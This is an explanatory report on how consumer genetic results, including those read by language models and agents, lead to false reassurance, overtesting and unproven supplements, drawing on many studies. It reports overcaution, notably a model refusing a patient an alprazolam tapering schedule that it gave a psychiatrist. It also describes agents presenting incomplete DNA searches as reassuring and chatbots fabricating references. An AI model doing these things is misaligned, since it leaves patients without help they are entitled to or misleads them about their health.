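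The same distinction matters in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a usually inherited thickening of the heart muscle that affects about 1 in 500 adults. It can cause heart failure and, rarely, sudden death. *Genetic testing and counseling for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (Miller, Brown and colleagues, 2024), which provides guidance for the US National Society of Genetic Counselors, reports that genetic testing finds a cause in 78% of patients diagnosed by age 21, but in only 33% of those diagnosed as adults.

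A woman may have a brother who developed the disease as an adult and has not had a genetic test. If a single inherited variant caused every case, she would have a 50% chance of carrying her brother's variant. At a 33% detection rate, a negative panel would lower that chance only to 40%. The true figure is probably lower because some cases have no single genetic cause, but her result does not rule the disease out. Miller and colleagues advise against giving such panels to healthy relatives before an affected family member has been tested.

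Many families with the disease have variants that nobody has recorded before, which laboratories classify as uncertain. Some companies that sell consumer panels report only variants already known to cause disease, so a customer who has inherited the variant responsible for the family's illness could receive a negative report. Miller and colleagues warn that this may falsely reassure customers. They recommend that close relatives continue having heart scans and electrocardiograms, usually every three to five years for adults, even after a negative panel.

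If the brother's test had identified the variant that caused his disease and his sister tested negative for it, she could stop the regular heart checks. But her report might read "negative" whether or not his test had identified the variant, and a model given only her DNA file could not distinguish the two cases.

### Low polygenic scores

A low polygenic score can reflect a lower risk, but not zero risk. In the earlier example of a disease with an average risk of 12%, someone at the 5th percentile still has a 5% risk. About a third of the people who develop that disease have below-average scores.

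These scores are also based mostly on common variants. A woman with a harmful BRCA1 variant can have a low polygenic score for breast cancer, so a model's report of "low genetic risk" would cover only part of her inheritance. Missing variants or a faulty comparison with the reference group can also make a score look too low, as may have happened with Brunelle's.

### Does reassurance change what people do?

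False reassurance does the most damage if it leads people to skip screening, ignore symptoms or take up unhealthy habits. The evidence that consumer tests cause these behaviors is weak.

In *Test-takers’ perspectives on consumer genetic testing for hereditary cancer risk*, Kilbride, Kessler and colleagues (2024) found no strong evidence in earlier research that tests of common variants had harmed customers or led them to make significant changes to their health habits. One of the larger studies, Gray and colleagues' *Personal Genomic Testing for Cancer Risk* (2017), followed 762 customers from the PGen study for six months. Customers with raised risk estimates for a cancer were not significantly more likely to have cancer screening, or to change their diet or exercise, than those with average or reduced estimates.

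That finding is somewhat reassuring, because a large drop in screening among low-risk customers would probably have produced a difference. But the comparison combined low-risk customers with average-risk ones, which could hide a small drop. Trials that compare people who receive genetic results with people who don't can also hide opposite reactions. If a high-risk result made some people exercise more and a low-risk result made others exercise less, the average might not change.

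The older tests mostly reported small differences in risk. A result such as "No BRCA variants detected" may affect people more, especially if they took the test because a relative had cancer. Kilbride and colleagues interviewed 30 customers of newer cancer tests, but chose only people with positive or uncertain results, so the interviews can't show how people react to negative results.

Lauro and colleagues surveyed just 29 people who had bought a newer type of test, which sequences 59 genes linked to cancer and heart disease. Seven said they had skipped genetic counselling because the test had found nothing. Only two of the 29 had fully negative results, so most of the seven must have had a variant of uncertain significance. The company's report did not show these variants prominently, and many participants did not realise they had one. Skipping optional counselling is not necessarily harmful,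 but 24 of the 29 had a family history of cancer, which a counsellor could have discussed with them.

Heart screening offers indirect evidence of false reassurance. Miller and colleagues report that, on average, 69% of relatives of people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy have the recommended heart checks, and that uptake depends significantly on whether the patient's genetic test was positive. Some families may be treating a negative test as a sign that the disease is not inherited. However, relatives of patients with negative tests may be at lower risk, and their doctors may reasonably suggest less frequent checks.

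More serious harm is feared but largely undocumented. Horton and colleagues ask doctors what they would say to a patient who started smoking again after a reassuring report, but this is a discussion question rather than a documented case.

Such harm would be hard to detect. 23andMe did not run a separate comprehension study for its expanded BRCA report, although it said that the report used concepts that at least 90% of people had understood in earlier studies. Instead, it gave the FDA customer service records showing that fewer than 0.1% of people who had viewed a cancer report had contacted the company about the points that customers need to understand. The FDA judged these data inconclusive, partly because customers who don't realise they have misunderstood a report have no reason to complain. A missed carrier might not develop cancer for decades, and perhaps nobody would connect it with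 the test.

A limited test can still do more good than harm. Suppose a million people without Ashkenazi ancestry take the 44-variant test, 1 in 400 carries a harmful BRCA variant, and the test detects 35% of the carriers. It would find 875 carriers and miss 1,625. The missed carriers are worse off only if the result stops them from doing something they would otherwise have done, such as asking for a full test. Most people with no family history would not have asked for one. False reassurance is most dangerous for people like Lily, who already have a good reason to see a doctor.

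### How a model can turn missing data into good news

An agent can search a customer's chip file for pathogenic BRCA1 and BRCA2 variants, find none and truthfully write "no harmful variants found". The customer may think the agent checked all of both genes, when the file contains only a small selection of positions in them.

Four problems can make the agent's search less thorough than it sounds:

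- The chip may not test the position.
- The chip may test the position but fail to detect the variant. The main UK Biobank chip detected only about 30% of very rare variants.
- The laboratory may have been unable to read the position, and the program may discard that line.
- The agent may keep only variants that ClinVar labels pathogenic, which removes new and uncertain ones.

The first two problems compound each other. If a chip tested for half of all harmful BRCA variants and detected 30% of those, it would find only 15% of all harmful variants. A customer who had a 10% chance of carrying one before the search would still have an 8.6% chance if the search found nothing. The 30% detection rate does not apply to the 44 variants in 23andMe's report, which the company has validated.

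Even validated tests sometimes fail to read a position. In the studies that 23andMe submitted to the FDA, two laboratories tested DNA from a carrier of one BRCA2 variant 162 times. They identified the variant 155 times and got no result seven times. The FDA summary lists this as 100% correct because it leaves out the tests without a result. In any of those seven tests, a program that discarded the unread position and then searched for harmful variants would have reported to the carrier that it found none.

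23andMe's BRCA report warns about its coverage in several places, including the overview and the frequently asked questions. A raw data file doesn't list the harmful variants that the chip leaves out, so an agent working from the file has to find that information elsewhere. Official documents can also mislead the agent. One warning in the FDA summary for the 44-variant version still says that the report detects "only three variants".

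### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Tests of general medical advice suggest that models often leave out important steps. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. A model could fail by recommending a harmful action or by omitting a necessary one.

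The 2026 version of the study evaluated 20 recent language models and four medical search tools. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every model was safer than no advice.

The omissions may have been less serious than they sound, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have added without being told. A customer reading about their own DNA is less likely to do so. Someone with a negative BRCA result could easily miss an unstated recommendation to keep having mammograms or to ask about a full test.

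General-purpose models performed better when asked to be complete, so a customer might get a better answer by asking what the file does not cover, although the study did not test this. Its cases came from ten specialties, none of them genetics, and no model interpreted a genome. The 80% figure describes the mix of severe errors in medical consultations and can't be used to estimate how often models give false reassurance about DNA.

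*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether models leave out more when they talk to patients than to doctors. It includes 22 pairs of similar cases, with one version written as a patient's question and the other as a doctor's. In one pair, someone is about to run out of the sedative alprazolam, which is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose but gave one when a psychiatrist asked.

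All five models in the comparison left out more information when the person asking was a patient. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average difference in harm from omissions was 0.38 points according to one AI grader and 0.22 according to another. The graders often disagreed about individual answers, and the two versions of each case differed in more than the person asking. Gringras also designed the cases so that caution and helpfulness would conflict, so they are not typical medical questions.

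This kind of withholding probably explains little false reassurance in genetics. The answers patients received were significantly worse only on actions that a cautious model might avoid, such as giving a dosing schedule. In the alprazolam case, Claude refused to provide the schedule but still warned the patient about the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. Telling someone that a DNA test missed most harmful variants is also cautious advice, so a model that doesn't mention a test's limits has more likely overlooked them than withheld them for safety.

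## Extra tests and unproven treatments after a genetic result

Someone who believes a misleading risk claim may get a scan they don't need, stop taking a medicine, or pay for a supplement that does nothing. Researchers have counted some of these actions among people who bought consumer genetic tests, but not among people who rely on a language model to interpret their DNA.

Overtesting is follow-up testing whose expected benefit does not justify its cost or harm. An unproven intervention is a treatment, supplement or diet that a person adopts because of a genotype, without good evidence that it helps people with that genotype. Neither term covers sensible follow-up. Someone whose chip file shows a harmful BRCA variant should have a clinical laboratory check it. If the laboratory confirms the variant, extra breast scans or even preventive surgery may be reasonable.

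Whether a test is excessive depends on what people could expect from it beforehand, not on the result. *Sharing behavior and health care utilization following direct-to-consumer genetic testing* (Van Steijvoort, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) reports that Australian genetics services tried to confirm consumer test results for 34 patients and succeeded for only three. The other 31 checks were not overtesting, because a laboratory check is much cheaper and safer than treating someone for a risk they don't have. But most of those patients needed the check only because of the false alarm.

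Unnecessary tests can also cause new false alarms. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a blood test so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it. A healthy person who has ten independent tests therefore has about a 40% chance of at least one abnormal result, which may lead to further tests.

### How many customers seek extra care

Van Steijvoort and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of consumer testing. The share of customers who showed their results to a health professional ranged from 1% to 57%, with a median of 30%. In the PGen study, 105 of 961 customers (11%) reported six months later that their results had led them to have tests, examinations or procedures. The review also lists a 9% figure from a subset of the same customers.

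A separate survey by Kaufman and colleagues found that 10% of customers had followed up with laboratory tests. The figure was 26% among those who had shared their results with a health professional and 2% among those who hadn't. Doctors may have ordered tests that customers would not otherwise have had, or customers already worried about their health may have been more likely to see a doctor.

The Scripps Genomic Health Initiative followed people who bought a discounted genetic test from Navigenics. Of the 3,639 who enrolled, 2,037 completed the first follow-up. In 2011, the researchers reported no measurable change in these participants' anxiety, fat intake, exercise or use of screening tests, according to MDedge.

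In *Impact of direct-to-consumer genomic testing at long term follow-up*, Bloss, Wineinger and colleagues surveyed 1,325 of the participants about a year after they received their results. Anxiety, fat intake and exercise were still close to their original levels, and 96.8% reported no distress about the test. About 42% said they intended to have at least one screening test more often, but earlier intentions had only weakly predicted who went on to have more tests.

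Participants with higher genetic risk estimates did not have more screening tests overall, but those who had shared their results with a doctor did. For six combinations of disease and test, people with a high risk estimate who had also talked to their doctor were especially likely to have the test. This follow-up is appropriate if the risk estimate is right, but an inflated estimate could lead to overtesting in the same way.

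The Scripps study had no comparison group of untested people, and many participants worked for health or technology companies. Van Steijvoort and colleagues also report that 27% of Scripps participants said their doctors had ordered additional tests because of their results. That is hard to reconcile with the lack of a measurable rise in screening, unless participants would have had many of those tests anyway.

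All these figures depend on people remembering their medical care and correctly identifying the reason for it. The Multiplex Initiative used health records instead. It covered 1,599 insured adults aged 25 to 40 in Detroit, whom researchers had offered a genetic test for eight common conditions. According to *Attitudes towards Social Networking and Sharing Behaviors among Consumers*, changes in doctor visits and medical tests over the following year did not differ significantly between people who took the genetic test and people who didn't. Only about 217 people took it, so the study could have missed a modest increase.

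A randomised trial is the best test of whether polygenic scores lead people to seek care. In *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score*, Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues (2025) gave Finnish volunteers online estimates of their ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes and coronary heart disease. Half received estimates that included polygenic scores, and half received estimates based on ordinary risk factors alone. About 80 days later, an estimated 9.0% of the polygenic score group and 8.5% of the other group had sought medical care because of the feedback.

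The difference was far from significant, but 87% of the 3,177 volunteers had dropped out before they reached that question. The results are compatible with about half to twice the odds of seeking care. Everyone in the trial also received some kind of risk estimate, so the trial can't show how people react to genetic information on its own.

None of these studies counted how many of the extra tests were unnecessary, and individual cases can be hard to judge. One 46-year-old PGen customer had a blood test after learning of a raised genetic risk of heart disease. The test showed very high cholesterol, and the customer received prescriptions for a statin and niacin. Doctors recommend cholesterol checks at that age regardless of genetic risk, and statins prevent heart attacks. But large trials in people with cardiovascular disease have found that adding niacin to a statin gives no extra protection.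 The genetic result may therefore have led to a worthwhile test, an effective drug and a drug of doubtful value.

Van Steijvoort and colleagues describe a survey of customers who had factor V Leiden or another variant that raises the risk of blood clots. Health professionals had advised 21% of them to repeat the test in a clinical laboratory and 13% to have tests for other clotting disorders. In 28% of cases, relatives had also taken a genetic test because of the result. This information might help a relative who is choosing a contraceptive pill, but for many others it would not affect treatment.

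Consumer tests can also lead to diagnoses that doctors have missed. In a survey of 23andMe customers with alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited condition that can damage the lungs and liver, 26% of those with a doctor's diagnosis received it only after their consumer test. Advice against all follow-up would therefore also do harm.

### Changes to medicines

In the PGen study, 54 of the 961 customers (5.6%) changed a prescription medicine or started a new one because of their results. Only nine of them did so without first consulting a health care provider, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital. The survey did not define "health care provider", so some customers may have consulted someone who could not prescribe drugs.

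About 91% of the customers had at least one result that predicted an unusual response to a drug, and each additional such result multiplied the odds of a medication change by 1.57. The number of warnings therefore seems to affect whether people change their medication. An agent that searches a whole DNA file can produce many more drug results than the eight or nine in these companies' reports.

One woman in the study had several risk factors for heart disease and took fenofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats. After her test predicted a higher risk of muscle damage from statins, a different class of drug, she cut her fenofibrate to every other day without asking her doctor. The researchers knew of no evidence that the variants in her test affected drugs like fenofibrate, and they thought undertreating her cholesterol was probably more dangerous than the side effect she feared.

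Another woman learned that she had a raised risk of blood clots if she took oestrogen. She consulted her doctor, stopped her contraceptive pill for a while and restarted at a lower dose. Doctors do not generally screen women for clotting variants before prescribing the pill, but once a woman knows she has one, it is reasonable to discuss alternatives. The two women acted on similar kinds of information, and the main differences were that the second had a relevant result and a doctor to discuss it with.

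### Surgery

Van Steijvoort and colleagues describe interviews with 11 women who had learned from a consumer test that they had a harmful BRCA variant. One had had her breasts removed to prevent cancer, and three others planned to. Three had had their ovaries removed, and four planned to after having children. The women's results prompted 30 tests among relatives, of which 13 were positive, and one of those relatives was found to have early breast cancer.

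The review does not state whether the women confirmed their results before surgery, but the company's report at the time covered only the three common Ashkenazi variants, which consumer tests detect reliably. So these cases better support the claim that a correct consumer result can lead to major and possibly life-saving treatment than the claim that false results cause needless operations.

The best-documented harm of this kind comes from clinical testing. After a teenage boy died suddenly, doctors found a variant in KCNQ1, a gene linked to long QT syndrome, a dangerous heart rhythm disorder. They diagnosed more than 20 of his relatives with the disorder and implanted a defibrillator in his brother. Ackerman and colleagues (2016), of the Mayo Clinic, later re-examined the family, found no sign of long QT syndrome in the relatives, and traced the death to a different gene.

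The laboratory had read the DNA correctly. The mistake was to treat the variant as proof of disease when the relatives' hearts showed no sign of it. A language model could make the same mistake, although a surgeon would still have to agree to operate. Nobody appears to have counted how many people have had surgery because of an unconfirmed consumer result.

### Habits hardly change

Companies and some researchers have argued that learning about a genetic risk will motivate people to live more healthily. Hollands and colleagues tested this claim by pooling 18 trials in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*. Besides the physical activity result already described, they found no significant effect on smoking, diet, drinking, sun protection, medication use or attendance at screening and support programmes.

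The null result is stronger for some habits than for others. Six trials with 2,663 smokers gave an odds ratio for quitting of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.35. If 10% of smokers would quit without genetic information, this interval corresponds to between 6.5% and 13% quitting with it. The information could therefore still lead up to three more people in every hundred to quit, or a similar number fewer.

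The estimated improvement in diet was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile of healthy eating to about the 55th. The result had borderline statistical significance. Most of the trials relied on self-reports, and Hollands and colleagues judged only four of the 18 to be at low risk of bias.

In the trials, people who learned that they had a high-risk genotype generally behaved much like those who learned that they didn't. These results do not support the fear that a bad genetic result makes people give up. They also undermine the claim that a genetic warning is worth giving solely to change someone's habits.

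Studies without a comparison group can look more encouraging. *Diet and exercise changes following direct-to-consumer personal genomic testing* followed 1,002 PGen customers, who reported eating an average of 0.11 more servings of vegetables a day after six months, or about one extra serving every nine days. People who have just bought a health test may have been planning to eat better anyway.

Some researchers are more optimistic about tests that come with specific advice. *Components, prospects and challenges of personalized prevention* cites newer trials in which lifestyle advice based on genotype increased people's motivation to change, but notes that nobody has established whether the motivation lasts after the trial ends.

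### Supplements are an easier response

People may be more willing to take vitamins or supplements than to change their diet or exercise. The PGen study found no significant link between cancer risk estimates and diet or exercise, but it also covered vitamins and supplements (GenomeWeb, 2016). Gray and colleagues found that 22.7% of men with a raised risk estimate for prostate cancer changed their use of vitamins or supplements, compared with 7.6% of men with average or reduced estimates.

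The study did not establish which supplements the men took or whether they came to any harm, but the choice of supplement can matter. In SELECT, a trial of about 35,000 men, 76 of every 1,000 who took vitamin E developed prostate cancer over seven years, compared with 65 of every 1,000 who took a placebo. A man who started taking vitamin E to offset a raised polygenic score might therefore increase his risk of prostate cancer.

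The REVEAL trials found a similar response to results for APOE, the gene whose common variants have the largest effect on the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The ε4 variant raises the risk. In the first trial, Green and colleagues (2009) studied 162 adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's and randomly assigned them to learn their APOE result or not. Over the following year, the two groups had similar levels of anxiety and depression. People who learned they had ε4 were more distressed about the test than those who learned they didn't, but their average distress was still low.

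These results are reassuring about carefully organised disclosure. The researchers excluded people with severe anxiety or depression, and participants received education and counselling. Someone who asks a chatbot to search their DNA file may see the same genetic result without having decided they want to know it.

Vernarelli and colleagues (2010) found that 16% of 272 REVEAL participants changed the supplements they took after learning their risk of Alzheimer's disease. The odds of a change were 4.75 times as high for people with ε4 as for people without it. Among people with ε4, changes in supplements were more common than changes in diet, exercise or medication. No supplement has been proved to prevent the disease.

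Hollands and colleagues analysed a related measure from REVEAL that combined changes to medicines and vitamins. People who learned their genotype were not significantly more likely to make a change than people who didn't. Among those who learned it, people with ε4 had 2.61 times the odds of making a change compared with people without it. Opposite reactions to good and bad results may have cancelled out, so the overall null result may not show how people respond to a false alarm.

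### Selling supplements by genotype

Companies sold supplements matched to DNA long before language models could recommend them. For *Nutrigenetic Testing* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office bought tests from four websites for 14 invented customers. Investigators used DNA from only two people, but gave each customer a different age and lifestyle.

All 14 reports warned of possible health problems, in terms so vague that they could apply to almost anyone. The advice differed between customers with identical DNA and followed the lifestyles that the investigators had made up. The reports advised customers who said they smoked to stop and those who said they didn't not to start. One website recommended "personalized" supplements for about $1,200 a year, which the investigators found were much the same as ordinary vitamins that cost about $35 a year.

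Anyone can repeat this check on a language model by uploading the same DNA file with two different descriptions of their lifestyle. Any differences in the advice must come from the descriptions or from random variation. They can also keep the description and change the file. If the advice stays the same, it probably depends little on the DNA.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against GeneLink and its former subsidiary, foru International. The companies had sold supplements for more than $100 a month that they said were customised to the results of a cheek swab. According to the commission, they claimed without adequate evidence that the products could compensate for genetic disadvantages and help with conditions such as diabetes, heart disease, arthritis and insomnia. Under the settlement, the companies needed at least two randomised trials to support any future claim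 that a product treated a disease. One commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, thought this standard was too strict for fairly safe products.

### The MTHFR variant

Many supplement recommendations involve MTHFR, a gene for an enzyme that helps the body use folate (vitamin B9). A common variant, rs1801133, makes the enzyme less active. Between 10% and 15% of white North Americans and more than a quarter of Hispanic people in the United States have two copies of it. Early studies linked the variant to blood clots, miscarriage and heart disease, but later research mostly did not confirm that it causes them.

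In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised doctors not to order MTHFR tests when investigating blood clots or repeated miscarriages, or for relatives of people with the variant. The result does not usefully predict either problem and would not change treatment. But most consumer chips include the variant, so customers can find the result in their raw data without a doctor ordering the test.

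Some websites and practitioners tell people with the variant to avoid folic acid, the form of the vitamin in most supplements and fortified foods, and to buy a more expensive form called methylfolate. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, people with two copies of the variant can process folic acid, and their blood folate is only about 16% lower than that of people with none. Folic acid is also the only form that trials have shown to prevent neural tube defects, serious malformations of a baby's brain and spine. A woman who switched to methylfolate before pregnancy because of her genotype would be giving up that proven protection.

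The same variant can also affect prescriptions. One of the two companies in the PGen study used it to predict side effects from methotrexate, a drug for cancer and inflammation, and warned 56.5% of its customers that their risk was raised. A warning given to so many people does little to identify those who need another drug. One doctor saw the warning and prescribed a different drug. The patient was pleased with the replacement, but nobody can tell whether methotrexate would have caused a problem.

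### Diets matched to DNA

In the DIETFITS trial, Gardner and colleagues (2018) tested whether a person's genes can be used to choose their diet. An earlier, smaller analysis had suggested that people with certain versions of three genes lost more weight on a low-fat diet, while people with other versions lost more on a low-carbohydrate diet. The researchers randomly assigned 609 overweight adults to one of the two diets for a year.

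The low-fat group lost an average of 5.3 kg and the low-carbohydrate group 6.0 kg, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Contrary to the genetic theory, people whose diet happened to match their genotype did not lose more than people with a mismatch. Individual results ranged from large losses to some weight gain, but these three genes did not explain why. The trial does not rule out every possible match between genes and diet.

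Trials of broader genetic advice have also been disappointing. Khil, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Effect of Knowledge of Personal Metabolic-Trait SNP Genotypes with Tailored Lifestyle Recommendations*) randomly assigned 53 overweight young adults in South Korea to receive either obesity-related genetic results with matching advice or genetic results about traits such as hair loss. After 18 months, the first group had gained an average of 1.05 kg and the second had lost an average of 0.40 kg. The difference was not significant, and only 18 people completed the trial.

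The advice was hardly personal. People with one risk variant were advised to eat less fat, those with another to limit snacks, and those with a third to avoid emotional eating. Most overweight people could reasonably get all three recommendations without a DNA test.

Khil and colleagues also summarise larger trials. In the Canadian NOW trial, people who received genetic advice had lost more body fat than a comparison group at three and six months, but not at 12 months. In Food4Me, people with a risk variant in the FTO gene lost more weight after learning about it, but they reported their own weight and the trial lasted only six months. Genetic advice may therefore help some people lose more fat or weight temporarily, but this would not show that the diet suited their genes.

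### Drug advice with better evidence

Some genetic results should change treatment. The HIV drug abacavir can cause a severe and occasionally fatal allergic reaction, mainly in people with the immune gene variant HLA-B*57:01. Mallal and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 1,956 patients either to be tested for the variant before treatment or to start the drug without testing. Patients who tested positive received other drugs. Skin tests confirmed allergic reactions in 2.7% of the untested group and none of the tested group.

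Like DIETFITS, this trial tested whether people do better when their treatment depends on their genotype, and for abacavir they did. Most drug-gene recommendations rest on less direct evidence, so CPIC, the expert consortium, grades them. Level A means doctors should use the genetic information when they prescribe, and level B means they could.

| Advice based on a genotype | Evidence |
|---|---|
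| Avoid abacavir with HLA-B*57:01 | A randomised trial found that testing prevented confirmed allergic reactions |
| Avoid the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, if possible, with a very slow CYP2C19 enzyme | CPIC recommends this because the drug works less well |
| Choose a low-fat or low-carbohydrate diet from three variants | DIETFITS found no benefit |
| Replace folic acid with methylfolate because of MTHFR | Only folic acid has been shown to prevent neural tube defects |
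| Take a supplement because of APOE ε4 | No supplement has been proved to prevent Alzheimer's disease |

Even well-supported drug advice applies only to people who need the drug. In *Physician-guided, hybrid genetic testing exerts promising effects on health-related behavior*, 238 of 241 participants had at least one variant that could affect a future prescription, but only two of them took an affected drug during the study. A model could reasonably tell the other 236 to keep the result for future prescriptions. If it presented every variant as a current health problem, it would warn nearly everyone.

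The DNA file may also lack the necessary information. In the PGen study, 23andMe tested for a nearby marker that people usually inherit with the abacavir variant, rather than for the variant itself. An agent that treats the marker as a definite result could wrongly tell someone that the drug is safe for them, so a clinical test is still necessary before treatment.

### What chatbots recommend

*PGxQA*, by Keat, Venkatesh and colleagues, tested how well five language models knew CPIC's guidance without looking it up. In one task, a model had to decide whether a person with a given genetic result should avoid a drug, change the dose or take it as usual. GPT-4o, the best of the five, was right 56% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In another task, it had to work out how active an enzyme was from a person's two copies of the gene, and it was right 43% of the time.

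When the researchers asked GPT-4o which drugs had actionable guidance for a particular gene, on average about a third of the drugs it listed had no such guidance. A customer who received such a list could not tell which warnings were supported.

Four specialists also scored GPT-4o's written answers to 15 questions, most of them from the kinds of people who consult pharmacogenetics services. They rated its accuracy 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.9 for answers by human experts. Many answers were good, but a few were dangerously wrong, including one about taking tacrolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection, after a liver transplant. The transplanted liver breaks down much of the drug, so the donor's genes matter as well as the patient's, but the patient's DNA file would not contain the donor's genes.

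These models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them. An agent that looks up CPIC's public tables should avoid many of the errors, because most of the answers are there. Nobody appears to have published the same test with current agents. The predictions for 88 drugs in Bloom's LessWrong post used newer models, but only one person's genes.

Diet and supplement advice is harder to assess because no equivalent database separates good recommendations from bad ones. The closest evidence comes from a study in BMJ Open that tested chatbots on general health questions. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

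Researchers rated 30% of 250 chatbot answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Problematic answers could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if the person followed them without professional guidance. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, areas in which companies sell many unproven products.

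The wording of the question made a large difference. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. "Which supplements should I take for my genes?" is open-ended in this way. It might be better to ask something narrower, such as whether any trial has shown that methylfolate helps people with a certain MTHFR genotype, but the study did not test genetic questions.

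The researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so probably fewer than half of answers to ordinary health questions are this bad. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, which would be more than half of all such answers. But it also states that quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the 29 probably includes answers from the milder category.

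Newer models can do much better on ordinary medical questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about a wrist injury. Reviewers found no inaccurate statements in 11 answers from ChatGPT 5.5. Four of 11 answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained at least one inaccurate statement, but the reviewers judged none of the answers potentially harmful. Few people sell miracle cures for this injury, so the test is weak evidence of how well chatbots answer questions about supplements.

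Language models still fabricate references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, depending on the set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of questions. An invented trial could make a supplement seem proven, and a customer would have to look for the paper to learn that it doesn't exist.

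No published study appears to have measured how often language models recommend unproven diets or supplements because of a genotype. The January report on an AncestryDNA file contains one example, in which Claude suggested lactase supplements to someone whose genotype meant they could probably digest milk. Following that advice would do little harm.

All the evidence that genetic results lead people to have extra tests, change their medicines or buy supplements comes from customers of testing companies and volunteers in trials. Researchers have not followed people who received such results from a chatbot, and there is no documented case of needless surgery after a model misread someone's DNA. A chatbot might cause more unnecessary follow-up than a company's report because it can search for far more variants and suggest a response to each one. Or it might cause less, because worried customers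 can ask it whether a test or supplement is worthwhile before paying for it.

The risk probably differs between types of follow-up, because a doctor usually has to approve a scan, a prescription or an operation, but anyone can buy a supplement such as vitamin E. In the PGen study, most customers consulted someone before they changed a medicine.

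## Safeguards and the dispute over unsupervised access

The errors described in the earlier sections arise at different points between the DNA file and the customer's decision, so no single safeguard can prevent them all.

| Error | Safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gene, allele or classification | Look up the variant in a current database | The database rarely gives the probability of disease |
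| A rare variant that the chip misread | Repeat the test in a clinical laboratory | Someone has to order and pay for the test |
| An explanation built from coincidences | Review each finding critically | The reviewer may make the same mistakes |
| A correct figure that the reader misunderstands | Give the absolute risk next to the average risk | The model needs a reliable baseline |
| A negative result that sounds like an all-clear | State what the test cannot detect | Readers may skip the warning |
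| An unnecessary treatment or change of dose | Ask a doctor or pharmacist first | Anyone can buy supplements without asking |

### Looking variants up

The evidence is strongest for database lookup. In *Precision Grounding* (2025), Du, Nagy and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise 50 variants, once with web search and once with attached records from ClinVar, ClinGen and GenCC (a database of links between genes and diseases). Average accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.02 with web search and 4.76 with the records.

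A score of 4 meant minor errors that did not change the interpretation, so web search already worked fairly well on average. However, it sometimes led GPT-4o to summarise the wrong variant, which did not happen with the records. The paper is less clear about whether the records prevented exaggeration. According to one passage, they eliminated mistakes about whether a variant was harmful, but according to another, GPT-4o could still overstate the harm with either method.

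Completeness also rose, from 4.10 to 4.94, but full marks required all the relevant information from the same three databases. The program fetched each record by its ClinVar number, so the test did not cover matching a line in a DNA file to the right record. The summaries were for clinicians, and nobody tested how customers would interpret them.

ClinGeX, the agent with 105 skills, also applies professional criteria to the evidence it finds. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (October 2026), its developers tested it on 223 cases. Across three types of task, it agreed with the expert answers an average of 71.7% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the best competing system.

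The developers describe three cases in which only ClinGeX matched the experts and the two competing agents overstated the evidence. For one gene-disease link, the experts rated the evidence "limited", while one agent rated it "moderate" and the other "definitive". The developers chose these cases to show ClinGeX at its best, so the examples don't indicate how often such overstatement happens.

ClinGeX can also raise false alarms. Among 79 variants, it flagged every harmful one but also about 8% of the others. If the same error rate applied to the 50 or so rare variants of uncertain significance in the average genome, and none were harmful, ClinGeX would flag about four.

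The developers also tested whether ClinGeX helped clinical genomics professionals. They gave 135 real cases to 45 professionals, who worked alone, with the general chatbot DeepSeek, or with ClinGeX. An expert panel judged whether their conclusions were substantially correct.

| Task | Correct alone | Correct with DeepSeek | Correct with ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the criteria for classifying a variant | 22.2% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
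| Interpreting genomes in rare disease | 28.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% |
| Making treatment decisions in cancer | 31.1% | 20.0% | 64.4% |

Across the three tasks, the professionals were right in 37 of 135 assessments when working alone, 30 when using DeepSeek and 78 when using ClinGeX. DeepSeek, the general chatbot, therefore gave no overall benefit even to specialists, who should be better than customers at spotting its mistakes. The study included no lay users, and ClinGeX is not a consumer product.

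### Asking for a second opinion

Bloom asked for a blunt review of his genome report, and the review exposed its weak findings, but that is one person's experience. No published study appears to have tested whether a second review by a language model reduces false alarms in DNA reports.

Related evidence is mixed. GPT-4o graded its own answers about variants too generously, and models from different companies gave the same wrong answers to hard genetics questions. A newsletter from the National Society of Genetic Counselors (2026) summarises a more encouraging study by Kopka and Feufel, who tested ten ChatGPT models on 45 real patient cases. The models gave more accurate advice about when to seek care when the prompt told them to acknowledge uncertainty and weigh several possibilities. The study tested the models' first answers, not their ability to review earlier ones.

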